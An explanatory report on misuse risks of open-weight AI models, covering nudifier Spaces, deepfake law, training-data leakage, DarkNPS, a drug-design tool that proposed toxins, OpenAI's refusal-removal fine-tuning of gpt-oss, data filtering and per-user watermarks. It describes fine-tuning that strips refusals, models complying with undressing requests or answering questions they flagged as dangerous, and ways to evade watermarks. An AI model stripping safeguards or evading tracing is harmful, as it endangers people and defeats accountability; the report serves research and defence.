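Researchers first had a language model read the code of the most popular Spaces, up to 100 for each of 14 tasks. Among those that produced images or video, only 3% contained any check on the output, and none checked the user's request or photograph. Because a model can have its own safeguards, the researchers also tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces. Seven of the nine complied when given an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to remove clothing.

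To see what people asked for, Bouchaud and Semenzin then published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages.

| Requests to the AI Forensics Spaces | Share |
|---|---|
| Sexual, out of all requests | 73% |
| Undressing or sexualising a person in the photograph, out of sexual requests | 83% |
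| Targeting a minor, out of sexual requests | 6.7% |
| Involving a recognisable person, out of all requests | 3.6% |

Women made up 95% of the people whom users wanted to undress or sexualise. A vision-language model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked only some of its decisions.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a minimum because nothing about their Spaces advertised sexual uses, but there are reasons to doubt this. Every request failed, so a determined user might have reworded the same request several times, and the researchers deliberately collected no data that would let them count individuals. People who only want to remove a background can also use many other tools, while people whom those tools refuse have to look elsewhere. The figures are good evidence that many people try to use these Spaces for abuse, but weaker evidence of how common such attempts are among Hugging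 Face's users.

Two days after its publication, the report prompted a letter to Hugging Face. The letter, on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), asked what review a Space went through before the public could use it.

### How far the comparison goes

Models of either kind can be copied faster than a site can delete them. The disguised uploads also suggest that searching for celebrities' names would miss many text adapters if people shared them the same way, but it isn't clear that they do. None of the studies of uncensored text models found anything comparable to Civitai's collection of models of real women.

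Private individuals are likely targets of both sexual content and sexual chatbots. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, describes how open-source image tools helped extend sexual image abuse from celebrities to ordinary people. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner could use a text model in the same way, and would probably have years of messages to train it on.

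In both cases, too, the harm comes from using a real person without consent, however explicit the result is. In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a follow-up for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) argue that a filter for abusive images therefore can't just look for nudity. They propose checking whether the output is sexual and whether it shows the same face as the uploaded photograph. By August, their prototype had found several Spaces that could undress people in photographs.

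Text has no identifier equivalent to a face in an image. Thousands of people may share a name, and a story can identify someone by her job and street without naming her. A model running on a home computer could not distinguish an invented "Anna" in a prompt from the user's consenting girlfriend or his neighbour. For the same reason, outsiders would find it hard to tell from a published adapter whether it imitates a real person.

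The marginal risk of text is probably lower as well. Image models replaced a skill that few people had, as Kapoor and colleagues noted, but most people can already write a crude sexual story about a neighbour. A realistic picture may also look like evidence that something happened, whereas readers know that anyone can invent a story. This argument is weaker for forged private messages, where a good imitation of someone's style could make a false exchange believable. It doesn't apply to chatbots like Florence's, which can hold a conversation.

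### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers have concentrated on images. The newest of the main laws, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amends the AI Act, and its ban on "nudifier" systems took effect on December 2. The amendment, as set out in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), bans AI systems that generate realistic "images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A second clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

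A provider breaks these rules if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

The ban probably doesn't cover written text. The phrase "similar material" could arguably include it, but the Act's rule on marking AI output lists text alongside audio, images and video, which suggests that lawmakers would have listed it in the ban too if they had meant to include it. The clause on child abuse material relies on definitions in an older directive that concern visual material and live performances. A voice chatbot such as CarynAI is a harder case, because the ban does cover audio. Courts have not had time to settle these questions.

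It is also unclear how much the ban will change. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest nudifier sites were still online on the day the ban took effect. Some of them may have been operating legally, since outsiders couldn't verify what safeguards they had. The ban may largely not cover private users of open-weight models, because the AI Act's duties for people who use AI systems generally exclude personal, non-professional activity.

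Those users are a matter for national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making and publishing fake sexual material of a person without their consent. As Bouchaud and Semenzin note, the directive also covers cyberstalking and cyberharassment, which can consist entirely of text. Member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

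In England and Wales, sharing an intimate photograph or film without consent is a crime even if a computer made it, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake one of an adult. Neither offence covers a written description, but sexual writing can still be illegal under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which applies to anything meant to be read or looked at. The Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. As introduced, the offence covered image generators but not text models. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026) mentioned in July that the UK had also taken steps to ban nudification apps.

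The Take It Down Act of 2025, the main US federal law on sexual deepfakes, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act covers only visual depictions, and it punishes publication but does not ban the tools used to make the images. The federal definition of child pornography is also limited to visual material, but obscenity law extends to writing, and prosecutors have used it against written material about child sexual abuse.

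Where the victim was an adult, the law that applied to Florence's chatbots was the federal cyberstalking statute, which doesn't mention AI or images. It covers repeated online conduct that is intended to harass or intimidate and that causes substantial emotional distress. A campaign against one woman fits this definition, but a fan who shares a sexual chatbot of an actress without wanting to frighten her fits it much less well, even if she finds out and is horrified. She might have a claim for defamation or for the use of her name and likeness, but she would first have to find out who made the chatbot.

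## Models trained on specialised data, and dangerous chemistry

While a personalised model learns how somebody writes, a model trained on laboratory records can learn things that few people know. Publishing its weights lets everyone else use that knowledge and may also reveal some of the records. The drug company in the scenario by Zhang and colleagues is worried about both.

General language models learn mainly from public text, which leaves out confidential measurements, most failed experiments and police laboratories' records of seized drugs. A small model trained on such material may be able to do a narrow task that a much larger general model can't.

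### What a model reveals about its training data

Language models memorise some of their training text. Researchers call a passage extractable if some prompt makes the model reproduce it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers could reconstruct certain copyrighted books almost completely from open-weight models. Larger models memorise more, and models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in the training data.

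Closed models also memorise a lot of text, and further training can make them reproduce it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's service and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. The articles came from the model's original training data, not the fine-tuning data, so a fine-tuned model can leak text that the person who fine-tuned it never had.

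Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model probably worries more about the data they added themselves, and the findings on this data conflict. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction rises sharply once a sensitive detail appears often enough in the fine-tuning data, though the threshold varied substantially between models and even between training runs. But *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that frequency was a poor predictor of which personal details a model would reveal.

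A model might be trained on someone's emails, where the phone number in their signature appears in every message and a friend's address appears only once. The first finding suggests that the phone number is much more likely to leak, but the second suggests that the address can't be assumed safe either.

Language and model size also affect how much a model leaks. In *Unintended Memorization*, models trained on the same collection of financial documents in seven languages leaked personal details at clearly different rates depending on the language. Models with 8 to 12 billion weights leaked more than smaller ones even without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning didn't consistently make them leak more. A maker therefore has to test a particular model to find out how much it leaks.

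Personal models may be safer to share as adapters. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters were highly resistant to extraction of their training data, even under a looser definition of memorisation. However, the attacker in these experiments could only prompt the model and read its output, whereas someone who downloads an adapter can also examine its weights. According to *Characterizing Memorization*, some researchers argue that tests can also overstate memorisation when their prompts contain hints, since a model given most of an address may simply guess the rest.

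A model trained on a drug company's data can leak valuable information without revealing a whole record. *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (2024) applied membership inference to models that predict the properties of molecules. This type of attack estimates from a model's output whether a given example was in its training data. The attacks identified some of the training molecules, so a competitor who already had a molecule in mind could learn that the company had studied it.

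The attacks didn't reconstruct unknown molecules, and they required the attacker to have data similar to the company's. But they needed only the model's output, so keeping the weights private and offering predictions online wouldn't fully prevent them. Models that represented each molecule as a network of connected atoms leaked least. The same kind of inference can help a data owner who suspects that somebody has trained on their data without permission, but proving it is a separate problem.

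### DarkNPS

Clandestine chemists make slightly altered versions of illegal drugs to get around the law. Forensic laboratories usually identify a seized powder by measuring the masses of its molecules, a technique called mass spectrometry, and comparing the result with reference data. A new drug has no reference data, so identifying it can take months, and people may be taking it in the meantime.

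DarkNPS is a model that helps laboratories identify designer drugs. The medical student Michael Skinnider, the computer scientist David Wishart and colleagues trained it on a database of known examples, compiled from forensic laboratories around the world. Scientific American's *How AI Could Prevent the Development of New Illicit Drugs* reports that the database had just over 1,700 entries when the work began in February 2021. Skinnider compares the model's task to predicting the next word of a sentence, with atoms and chemical bonds in place of words.

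DarkNPS generated about 8.9 million structures that might be future designer drugs and learned which were more likely to reach the market. When a laboratory measures the mass of an unknown drug, the model can rank the structures that match it.

The researchers tested DarkNPS on 196 drugs that appeared after its training. According to the University of British Columbia, where Skinnider did the research, the generated structures included over 90% of these drugs. Using only a drug's mass, the model ranked the correct structure in its top ten 72% of the time, and adding a second routine measurement raised this to 86%. Its top-ranked structure was correct 51% of the time. A chemist would still have to confirm the answer, but having ten candidates to check makes this much easier.

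Only approved users can get DarkNPS, through a data hub run by the US Drug Enforcement Administration, the US standards institute NIST and Germany's federal police. A Scientific American reporter attributes the restriction to the risk that the model could give illicit chemists a "roadmap" to new drugs, but doesn't quote the researchers saying so. UBC's announcement says that the hub distributes the model securely, without giving a reason, and the abstract of the researchers' preprint, *A Deep Generative Model Enables Automated Structure Elucidation of Novel Psychoactive Substances*, discusses only identification. The risk is a plausible reason for the restriction, but these accounts don't establish that it was the researchers' own.

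The roadmap would also be incomplete. DarkNPS doesn't predict what a molecule does to a person, so its list doesn't distinguish a popular drug from a useless or lethal one. Alex Krotulski, who manages a programme that tracks new drugs, expects it to do well on small variations of existing drugs but to miss drugs with very different structures. It is unclear how widely agencies use DarkNPS. UBC named four users, including the European Union's drug monitoring centre, but an official there told the reporter that the centre wasn't using it. The other three didn't reply.

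Wishart suggested that governments could ban the predicted drugs before anyone made them. Alex Stevens, a professor of criminal justice, objected that scientists were probably already studying quite a few of the molecules as possible medicines, and that a ban would make that research harder. Skinnider and Wishart both thought blanket bans unlikely.

### A drug-design program that proposed poisons

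In 2021 an international security conference asked how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, tested this with their own software, which they normally used to look for non-toxic medicines. They set it to look for toxic molecules similar to a known nerve agent. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that it generated 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. These included some existing chemical weapons and many new molecules that might be toxic.

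Fabio Urbina, who ran the experiment with colleagues, called it "a little surreal" because the process was so similar to the company's ordinary work. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the resulting paper as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs, many of which had apparently thought of toxicity only as something to avoid.

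The number 40,000 is less alarming than it sounds, because the program produced only structures, which describe how atoms connect, and predictions that they would be toxic. Nobody made the new molecules or tested the predictions. To turn a structure into a weapon, somebody would have to work out how to make the chemical, obtain the materials, make enough of it without being poisoned or caught, and find a way to use it. Very toxic chemicals were also known long before 2021, so a longer list may not have been what a would-be attacker needed.

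DarkNPS and the drug-design software were narrow tools for generating molecules, not general chatbots, and neither was trained to refuse requests. Measures of how far open language models lag behind closed ones therefore don't capture the risk from tools like these. Their owners can limit that risk mainly by controlling who has a copy.

A general language model poses a different problem, because it can explain a procedure, answer follow-up questions and suggest what went wrong. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much of this help a determined attacker could get from an open model.

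### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers often test an open model's safety by checking how often it refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this measures the released version, which an attacker can change. So these OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to find out how dangerous it could become. They trained one version to stop refusing, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

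The hypothetical attacker had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker is much more capable than the hobbyists who make most uncensored models. The model kept its general abilities after its refusals were removed, and it then refused almost no harmful requests.

For biology, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed o3 and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). They used a version of o3 without refusals, and got around the open models' refusals where necessary.

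| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

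The model answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at debugging protocols. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

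The comparison probably overstates the difference between gpt-oss and its open rivals, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the rivals for biology, as an attacker could. It may also understate how dangerous gpt-oss could be, since another team might find a better way to train it. OpenAI staff did most of the testing and had a stake in the result, although SecureBio's involvement makes it more credible.

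OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. But by the time gpt-oss came out, the company was treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as having reached that level. Open models have improved greatly since then, so the finding about gpt-oss is weak evidence about the risk of releasing a model in December 2026.

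The gpt-oss study also provides almost no information about chemistry. OpenAI's risk framework puts biological and chemical threats in the same category, but all of the study's threat tests in that category concerned biology.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If fine-tuning can remove refusals so easily, a developer might do better to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on text with and without material related to biological threats.

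The filter first searched every document for words on a list. One version removed any document that contained at least two of them, which eliminated about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. In a gentler version, used for the final stage, a separate classifier checked the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless were kept. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for the whole of training.

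The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject and about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else O'Brien and colleagues tested. They then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

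Harmless fine-tuning didn't undo the protection either. When the researchers trained the models on general encyclopaedia text, the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been removed from their training data, while a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working. This makes filtering significantly better suited to open-weight models, because ordinary users can weaken refusals without meaning to.

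A filtered model could still answer questions when the researchers put the relevant passage in its prompt, so a search tool could supply much of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that the user could usually do that search without the model. Combining filtering with a safeguard added after training made the models harder to misuse by supplying text, but no combination withstood an attacker who also fine-tuned the model.

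Ten thousand steps isn't many, either. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards, and someone who can run a short training session can probably run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to get than computing power. They took their biology texts from public research material on weapons-related knowledge, which cost more than $200,000 to produce even though it was a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous information. If they are right, the difficulty of getting specialised data is a barrier to misuse, and anyone who publishes such data, or a model that leaks it, lowers that barrier.

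OpenAI's experience suggests that a partial reduction isn't enough. The company roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no sign that this made the model worse at biology. They compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not similarly reduced, though the two models may have differed in other ways too. Half of a large collection probably still contains most of the facts.

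Filtering also can't address most of the misuse described in earlier sections. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Developers couldn't stop a model from imitating a neighbour or writing a sexual story by removing a similarly small set of documents.

*Deep Ignorance* covered only biology, and it tested small models that weren't trained as chatbots, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Its filtering method could be applied to chemistry but might not work as well there. Dangerous chemistry may overlap more with what students and industrial chemists need to know. A filter would then have to remove more useful material or leave in more dangerous material.

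### What tests of chemistry have found

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, reports that AI developers and the British and American government institutes now treat a major chemical, biological or cyber attack involving AI as a credible concern. The amount of harm may differ between these kinds of attack. A pathogen can spread from person to person, while the harm from most chemicals depends on how much somebody makes and releases, as noted in a forum discussion under *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*. An attacker who learns more about chemistry still has to produce enough of the chemical to cause harm.

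The best official figures on chemistry cover leading models in general. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on more than 280 difficult, open-ended chemistry questions. Experts with doctorates scored 48%, and models first beat that score in the third quarter of 2024. Models also became better than experts at diagnosing problems with experiments, and began to write laboratory instructions that seemed feasible. The institute confirmed some of these instructions in a laboratory.

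The report doesn't give separate chemistry results for open-weight models. But open models trail closed ones by months rather than years, and closed models overtook the chemists more than two years ago, so the best open models have probably overtaken them too. However, the institute's evidence that AI helps novices comes mainly from biology and may not apply to chemistry.

DualChem, a newer test, focuses on chemistry that could be used for either research or harm. Scale AI, a data company, developed it with advice from the US government's AI testing centre, now called CAISI. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 leading models averaged about 50% on its 600 questions, and the best scored about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% alone and about 48% with help from a model.

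The improvement was large, but it left them at about the level of an average model. They may have mostly passed on the model's answers rather than combining them with their own knowledge. The test also used written questions, so it doesn't show that the same people would have done better in a laboratory.

Models often identified a question as one that might be dangerous and answered it anyway. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with those of experts. Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may not be enough. The published summary doesn't report results separately for open and closed models.

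American officials have tested particular open-weight models for other dangers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the same centre under its earlier name, examined the model's safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The centre left the model's trained refusals in place, and notes that its results are therefore a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

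For chemistry, the assessment includes only general science scores. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, while three leading American models scored between 91% and 96%. This suggests that the model can answer many ordinary chemistry questions, but it doesn't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon. CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another open-weight model, similarly covered scientific knowledge, along with cybersecurity, software and mathematics. As of December 2026, no official institute seems to have published a chemical-risk test of a named open-weight model.

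The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes Meta's tests of its own open programming model, Code World Model. The model did no better than similar open models on a set of chemical and biological tests, and its developers concluded that releasing it was unlikely to increase the risk of a catastrophe. This argument about marginal risk is reasonable, but it depends on the earlier models having been safe enough to release. The summary also combines the chemistry and biology results.

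The makers of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, tested by hand whether it could give useful instructions for improvised weapons or predict whether given instructions would work. *Apertus* (2025) judges the risk "sufficiently mitigated". Spot checks like these can catch obvious problems, but they can't rule out that the model might give dangerous help to a more persistent user or after fine-tuning.

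The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) at least reports chemistry separately, using a public set of multiple-choice questions. It warns that a high score doesn't in itself demonstrate an ability to develop or use chemical weapons. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than solving an unexpected problem in a laboratory, and a model could learn the answers to a public test during training. A low score would be more informative, since a model that can't answer the questions probably can't help much with developing or using such weapons.

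These tests show that leading models know a lot of chemistry and sometimes share it even when they recognise a risk. They don't measure how much a fine-tuned open-weight model would help someone carry out a chemical attack. To estimate that, an institute would need to repeat OpenAI's worst-case exercise for chemistry and compare people using the altered model with people using the internet and existing tools. It could use harmless tasks that require similar skills, and keep the details private.

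### Should specialised models be public?

The case for restricting a model like DarkNPS is strong. Its legitimate users are mostly forensic and public health laboratories, which a data hub can identify and approve. Limiting access to them preserves nearly all the benefit without giving illicit chemists millions of ideas for new drugs. The hub can also approve more users later, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

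Restricting access still has drawbacks, and may shut out the people who need the model most. The official at the European drug monitoring centre said that many well-resourced laboratories can identify an unknown drug with another technique that needs no reference data. DarkNPS would be more useful to smaller laboratories and to hospitals in poorer areas, which could also find it harder to get approval. Outside scientists without access also can't check the reported accuracy or adapt the model to medicines and other molecules, as Skinnider and Wishart hope people will.

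The balance is different for a general open-weight model that happens to be good at chemistry. Thousands of students, teachers and companies might have legitimate uses for it, and no hub could vet them all. Restricting one such model would also achieve little if equally capable ones were already available. Filtering out a small body of dangerous knowledge seems better than withholding the whole model, provided the filtering works.

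Researchers can publish some of their work and withhold the rest. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but not the documents their filter had removed. Wallace and colleagues published their results and a general description of their methods, but kept the altered versions of gpt-oss private. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, argues for more such options between open and closed release. These arrangements need someone to decide who gets access and to handle appeals, which is expensive for a small research group.

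Some protections don't depend on who has the model. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) recommends that an AI system in an automated laboratory should be able to propose experiments but have no authority to run them. The laboratory would check who was asking, restrict which chemicals and actions were available, keep records and have an emergency stop independent of the AI. These controls would work just as well if the proposal came from an uncensored model on somebody's laptop. They wouldn't stop a person with their own equipment, who would still have to obtain the materials and do the work by hand.

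## Watermarks that trace a text to an account

A company that lets only approved users reach a model may still want to know which of them produced a harmful text found elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues designed PersonaMark for this purpose. It watermarks everything the model writes with a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a holder of the key can detect. Each user gets a different pattern, so the company can search for the account behind a text, whereas an ordinary text watermark shows only that a particular model probably produced it.

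### Marking words

PersonaMark adapts an earlier method for marking individual words, described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). A model usually has several reasonable options for the next word. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses the previous word to make a seemingly random split of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists, then slightly raises the scores of the green words. The model can still pick a red word when no other word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", but over a whole passage it uses more green words than chance would produce.

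Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens without having the model. In one example, the green lists covered a quarter of the vocabulary, so a text of 36 tokens should have contained about 9 green ones by chance. It contained 28, which had a probability of about 6 in 100 trillion.

The detector turns the count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the count expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which should happen for about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. At this threshold they detected 98.4% of marked texts 200 tokens long.

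Computer code and memorised quotations are harder to watermark because the model has few choices of what to write next. Repetition can also cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a journalist who repeats the name twenty times produces twenty green words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

Everyone who uses the model gets the same lists, so a match doesn't identify anyone. Giving each account its own lists would fix this, but it can damage the writing. Zhang and colleagues built a version for comparison in which each user had one permanent green list. With it, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, stopped following instructions and produced maths or code when asked for a story. The researchers concluded that it would be better to mark whole sentences, because there are far more possible sentences than words in a vocabulary.

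### How PersonaMark marks sentences

When a logged-in user sends a request, the software writes the answer one sentence at a time.

1. The model drafts several candidates for the next sentence.
2. A grammar program labels the role of each word in each candidate, such as subject, verb or object. "The old dog chased a cat" and "The young girl read a book" get the same string of labels.
3. The software joins this string to the user's identifier and feeds both into a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. It reduces this number to 0 or 1.
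4. It throws away the candidates that gave 0 and keeps the best-ranked of the rest. If none is left, it drafts more.
5. It moves on to the next sentence. Sentences of five words or fewer go unmarked, since short sentences offer too few alternatives.

Almost all sentences in the finished text give 1 with that user's identifier. With anyone else's identifier, about half should give 1 and the rest 0.

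To trace a text, the company repeats the grammatical analysis and the hash with every user's identifier in turn. For each user it calculates

$$z = \frac{p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}},$$

where $p$ is the share of sentences that give 1 and $n$ is the number of sentences. This is the same test that Kirchenbauer and colleagues apply to words. Zhang and colleagues also use the same threshold of 4.

The paper's worked example is a love story about two students. The marked version had a z of 5.0, which fits a text of 25 sentences that all carry the mark, since $p$ is then 1 and 0.5 divided by 0.1 is 5. Replacing many of the words with synonyms removed the mark from only three sentences, because a synonym usually plays the same grammatical role as the original word. The synonyms were often absurd, such as "fortune's barbarous hand" for "fate's cruel hand". With 22 of 25 sentences still marked, $p$ is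 0.88 and z is 3.8.

Zhang and colleagues treat 3.8 as convincing, but it is below their own threshold.

The unmarked version of the story had a surprisingly high score of 2.694. That fits 23 marked sentences out of 31, when chance would give 15 or 16. One likely reason is that the model repeated itself. The passage about a tragic accident appears twice, almost word for word, and a repeated sentence always gives the same result. Counting repeated sentences once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues do with phrases, would probably have lowered the score.

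### Searching 100,000 accounts

A score of 3.8 would be strong evidence if the company had suspected one user from the start and tested only that account, but it is much weaker if the company tested every account and picked out the match. For an innocent account, each sentence is effectively a coin toss. The table shows how often 25 tosses would produce a given result, and how many of 100,000 innocent accounts would match by luck.

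| Matching sentences out of 25 | z at the lower limit | Chance for one innocent account | Expected innocent matches in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 or more | 3.8 | 0.00008 | 8 |
| 23 or more | 4.2 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| 24 or more | 4.6 | 0.0000008 | 0.08 |
| All 25 | 5.0 | 0.00000003 | 0.003 |

If the company found the damaged love story online and accepted any account that matched 22 or more sentences, it would flag about eight innocent accounts along with the right one. Picking the account with the highest score wouldn't be reliable either, because there is a 62% chance that at least one innocent account would match 23 or more sentences and outscore the right one.

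The threshold of 4 doesn't prevent false matches to innocent accounts. A text of 25 sentences needs 23 matches to pass, and about one innocent account in 100,000 will have that many by chance. The paper's experiments used 16 sentences by default, and a text of that length scores at most 4.0, even if every sentence matches. About 1.5 innocent accounts in 100,000 would match on all 16.

The usual correction is to divide the error rate the company will tolerate by the number of accounts it searches. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) applies this to image watermarks, with registries of up to a million keys. A company that wants at most a 1% chance of naming any innocent user among 100,000 would have to limit the error rate for each account to 1 in 10 million. A text of 25 sentences would meet that limit only with a perfect score.

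Longer texts make false matches much rarer. If 44 of 50 sentences matched, the same 88% share as in the damaged story, the search would return only about 0.0016 innocent accounts on average. A shorter list of suspects also helps. If only 200 of the drug company's employees can use its model, the chance that any innocent employee would match on 22 of 25 sentences is less than 2%.

These figures depend on each sentence being an independent toss, so repetitive writing would make them worse. Zhang and colleagues write that only the right user's hash function will test positive. That is fair for a comparison between two users, but unreliable in a search of 100,000.

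### Results and limits

Zhang and colleagues tested PersonaMark on four small open models and found that it distinguished marked from unmarked text almost perfectly. After they replaced 40% of the words, the AUC was still 0.97, meaning a randomly chosen marked text would score higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one 97% of the time. These results show how well the mark can be detected, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often a search through many accounts names the wrong one.

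PersonaMark's text also read better than text watermarked with a permanent word list for each user. Four graduate students found PersonaMark's text more fluent in about 89% of comparisons and closer to the unmarked output in about 78%. But the word-list text was poor, especially on Phi-3.5-mini, where PersonaMark won every comparison.

Testing one text against 100,000 accounts took 3.86 seconds. The time grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so 10 million would take between six and seven minutes. Most of the computation goes into writing the text, because the model has to develop many candidate sentences to produce one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more time and computing power than ordinary generation.

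They also say that the method doesn't work on a single sentence, which would match about 50,000 of 100,000 accounts by chance. But they argue that people usually ask for at least a paragraph, and that sentences requested one by one would each carry the mark. The company could then test the sentences together, but only if it knew that they came from the same person. A fake social media account might post one or two sentences at a time, and so might a chatbot that imitates somebody's text messages.

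### Who controls the generation

PersonaMark works only if the company controls how the model generates text, as it does in the hosted setting that Zhang and colleagues assume. Software separate from the model's weights adds the watermark by drafting sentences and discarding some of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with different software that doesn't add a watermark. The word-level method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed for proprietary models, has the same limitation.

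Neither method would therefore help with CopyCop, whose operators probably run an uncensored model on their own servers, or with a fan who trains a sexual chatbot of an actress at home. If an employee of the company in the famous-host example copies and publishes the weights, text from the copy won't carry anybody's mark. For this reason, some researchers have tried to train watermarks into the weights.

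Account watermarks are still useful for open-weight models that a company hosts for other people. A service that lets users design chatbots could watermark each user's output, whether the underlying model is open or closed.

But as unmarked models spread, innocent users of marked ones are more likely to be wrongly identified. Suppose someone writes an abusive article with an uncensored model at home, and the company searches its 100,000 accounts for the author. With 25 sentences and a threshold of 4, the search would return about one match on average, and any match would be false.

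### Other ways to mark many users

The same search problem affects word-level marks. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, give the general formula. If an unmarked text has probability $p$ of matching one key, the probability that it matches at least one of $M$ keys is

$$1-(1-p)^M.$$

The researchers simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 texts, averaging 149 tokens, and added keys for up to 9,000 users who had written nothing. They adjusted the threshold to the number of users to keep the overall false alarm rate the same. The table gives the share of watermarked texts that they traced to the right user with a version of the green-list method.

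| Number of users | 1 false alarm in 1,000 | 1 false alarm in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 55% |

A provider that wants very few false alarms therefore has to let many marked texts go untraced. But when Fernandez and colleagues tested a threshold this strict on unedited marked texts, the search never picked the wrong user.

The z-test gave far more false alarms than the theory predicts when it was run on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten different keys. It is unreliable for short or repetitive text. One ordinary passage had so many repeated tokens that the calculated probability of its scoring that high by chance was $10^{-21}$. Replacing the z-test with an exact calculation and ignoring repetitions brought the false alarm rate almost exactly to the predicted level.

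In *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, Fu and Russell (2025) examined systems that use one mark both to detect model-written text and to identify the user it was written for. As the number of user keys rose from 20 to 2,000, the false alarm rate, or the share of unmarked texts wrongly flagged, rose from 17.8% to 29.5%. They proposed reserving some words for a common mark and the others for the user's mark. The system then looks for a user only if it finds the common mark. With this change, the false alarm rate no longer rose with the number of users and was 9.5% at 2,000 keys.

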